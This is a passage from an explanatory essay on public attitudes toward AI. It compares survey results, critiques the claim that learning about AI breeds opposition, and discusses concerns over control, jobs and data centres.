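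The share of people who like AI depends heavily on the question asked. It was 9% in a Gallup survey that offered a middle option, but in a Quinnipiac University poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm. All five surveys still found more people negative than positive. Party loyalty cannot account for most of the concern, since 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in Pew's survey.

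Part of the change since 2021 may come from what people have in mind when they answer. Pew's earlier question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. The 2026 question used only the term "artificial intelligence (AI)". AI has also changed far more than nuclear power has. Someone could have been happy with speech recognition in 2021 and dislike software that could do her job in 2026 without having changed her mind.

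The European surveys avoid some of these problems by asking about several technologies in one question. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of people in the EU who expected AI to have a positive effect fell from 61% to 55%, while the share for nuclear energy rose by 10 points and overtook the share for AI. The switch from online questionnaires in some countries makes both changes uncertain, but if it had made people more negative in general, that would not explain why the two shares moved in opposite directions.

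### Does learning about AI put people off?

Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, explains the trend simply: the more people learn about AI, the less they seem to want it. In the surveys by Gallup and Bentley University that Wilkins cites, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

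The two trends do not show that one caused the other. Both could have risen because AI was in the news more and some of that news was bad. Also, even if the extra 6% had all become knowledgeable in the final year and all turned against AI, they would account for only 6 of the 8 points. People who already considered themselves knowledgeable may have learned more, but the survey question could not detect that.

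Wilkins also says attitudes to AI were improving until 2025. If people were also becoming more familiar with AI during those years, learning about it cannot explain why they later turned against it, unless what they learned had changed.

National averages also don't show how individuals changed their minds. The 8-point rise could mean that 8 people in every 100 turned against AI and nobody moved the other way, or that 20 turned against it and 12 moved the other way. To find out whether learning played a part, researchers would have to measure the same people's knowledge and attitudes more than once. Even then, people might have read up on AI because they were already worried about it. These surveys also asked people how knowledgeable they felt, which can be misleading, as it was with the strongest opponents of GM food.

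AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) includes a comparison in which 84% of AI experts but only 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%. This gap doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes people optimistic, because people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to become experts in it, and many experts earn their living from it. The familiarity hypothesis about nanotechnology rested on the same sort of comparison, and supported the opposite conclusion from Wilkins's.

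### Examples of what AI can do

A September 2026 poll seems to show that information can make people trust AI more. Morning Consult showed 1,522 American adults 65 positive examples of AI in use, and trust in AI rose from 41% before the examples to 55% afterwards (Scribner, 2026, *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*).

The most persuasive examples were about protecting people from harm. One was a tool that identified more than 130,000 military veterans at risk and helped connect them with care. Others detected bank fraud, found signs of pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis, gave early warning of extreme weather, and reduced deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by about 20% at one hospital system. Between 54% and 56% of people said each example made them trust AI more.

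The 14-point rise is more informative than those percentages. If nobody moved the other way, it means that about a quarter of those who did not trust AI at the start said they did by the end. Many of the people who said an example increased their trust must have trusted AI already, so those percentages do not mean that trust rose by more than half.

Even that figure probably exaggerates the effect. Scribner describes no comparison group that saw different information, and anyone who has just read 65 success stories can guess which answer the pollster wants. The Hart poll on nanotechnology had a similar weakness, but it mentioned risks, while Morning Consult gave only good news. A fairer test would randomly assign people to read about successes, failures, both or neither, and question them again weeks later.

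The results are compatible with the growing concern in other polls, because a person can trust software that looks for tumours and still be more worried than excited about AI as a whole. In the nanotechnology experiments, too, people's opinions depended on which application the researchers emphasised. Learning that a system performs well is also useful only to people who accept that performance is what matters.

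### Objections that performance cannot answer

Many objections to AI are about who controls it and who gains from it. In a poll that Scribner cites, 72% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. They could accept that AI is getting better at detecting cancer and still doubt that it should decide who gets a loan or a prison sentence. According to Stanford's report, 64% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. Proof that AI does the work well would give people who fear losing their jobs more reason to worry.

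Europeans have similar reservations about technology in general. In the Commission's survey, 61% agreed that science and technology could improve everyone's lives but mostly help people who are already better off, and a majority agreed in every EU country. Half said that they could no longer trust scientists to tell the truth about controversial subjects, because scientists depend more and more on money from industry. 57% said that decisions about science and technology should be guided by moral and ethical issues rather than the potential for discoveries and new technologies.

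Some of these views rest on facts that researchers could check, such as who has gained from earlier technologies or whether industry funding changes a study's results. Others are judgements about fairness, on which well-informed people can disagree. Polls that record only whether people are for or against AI cannot separate these two kinds of view. They also cannot separate people who think driverless cars are dangerous from people who think they are safe but don't want a few companies to own them all.

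People probably oppose data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, for the same mixture of reasons. According to Gallup's *Energy* page, 7 in 10 Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it, compared with 34% who strongly oppose a local nuclear plant. A developer could answer a neighbour's question about water or electricity use with a reliable figure. But if the neighbour objects to living beside a building that makes money for a company she distrusts, the developer would have to offer her a share of the benefits or a say in the decision.
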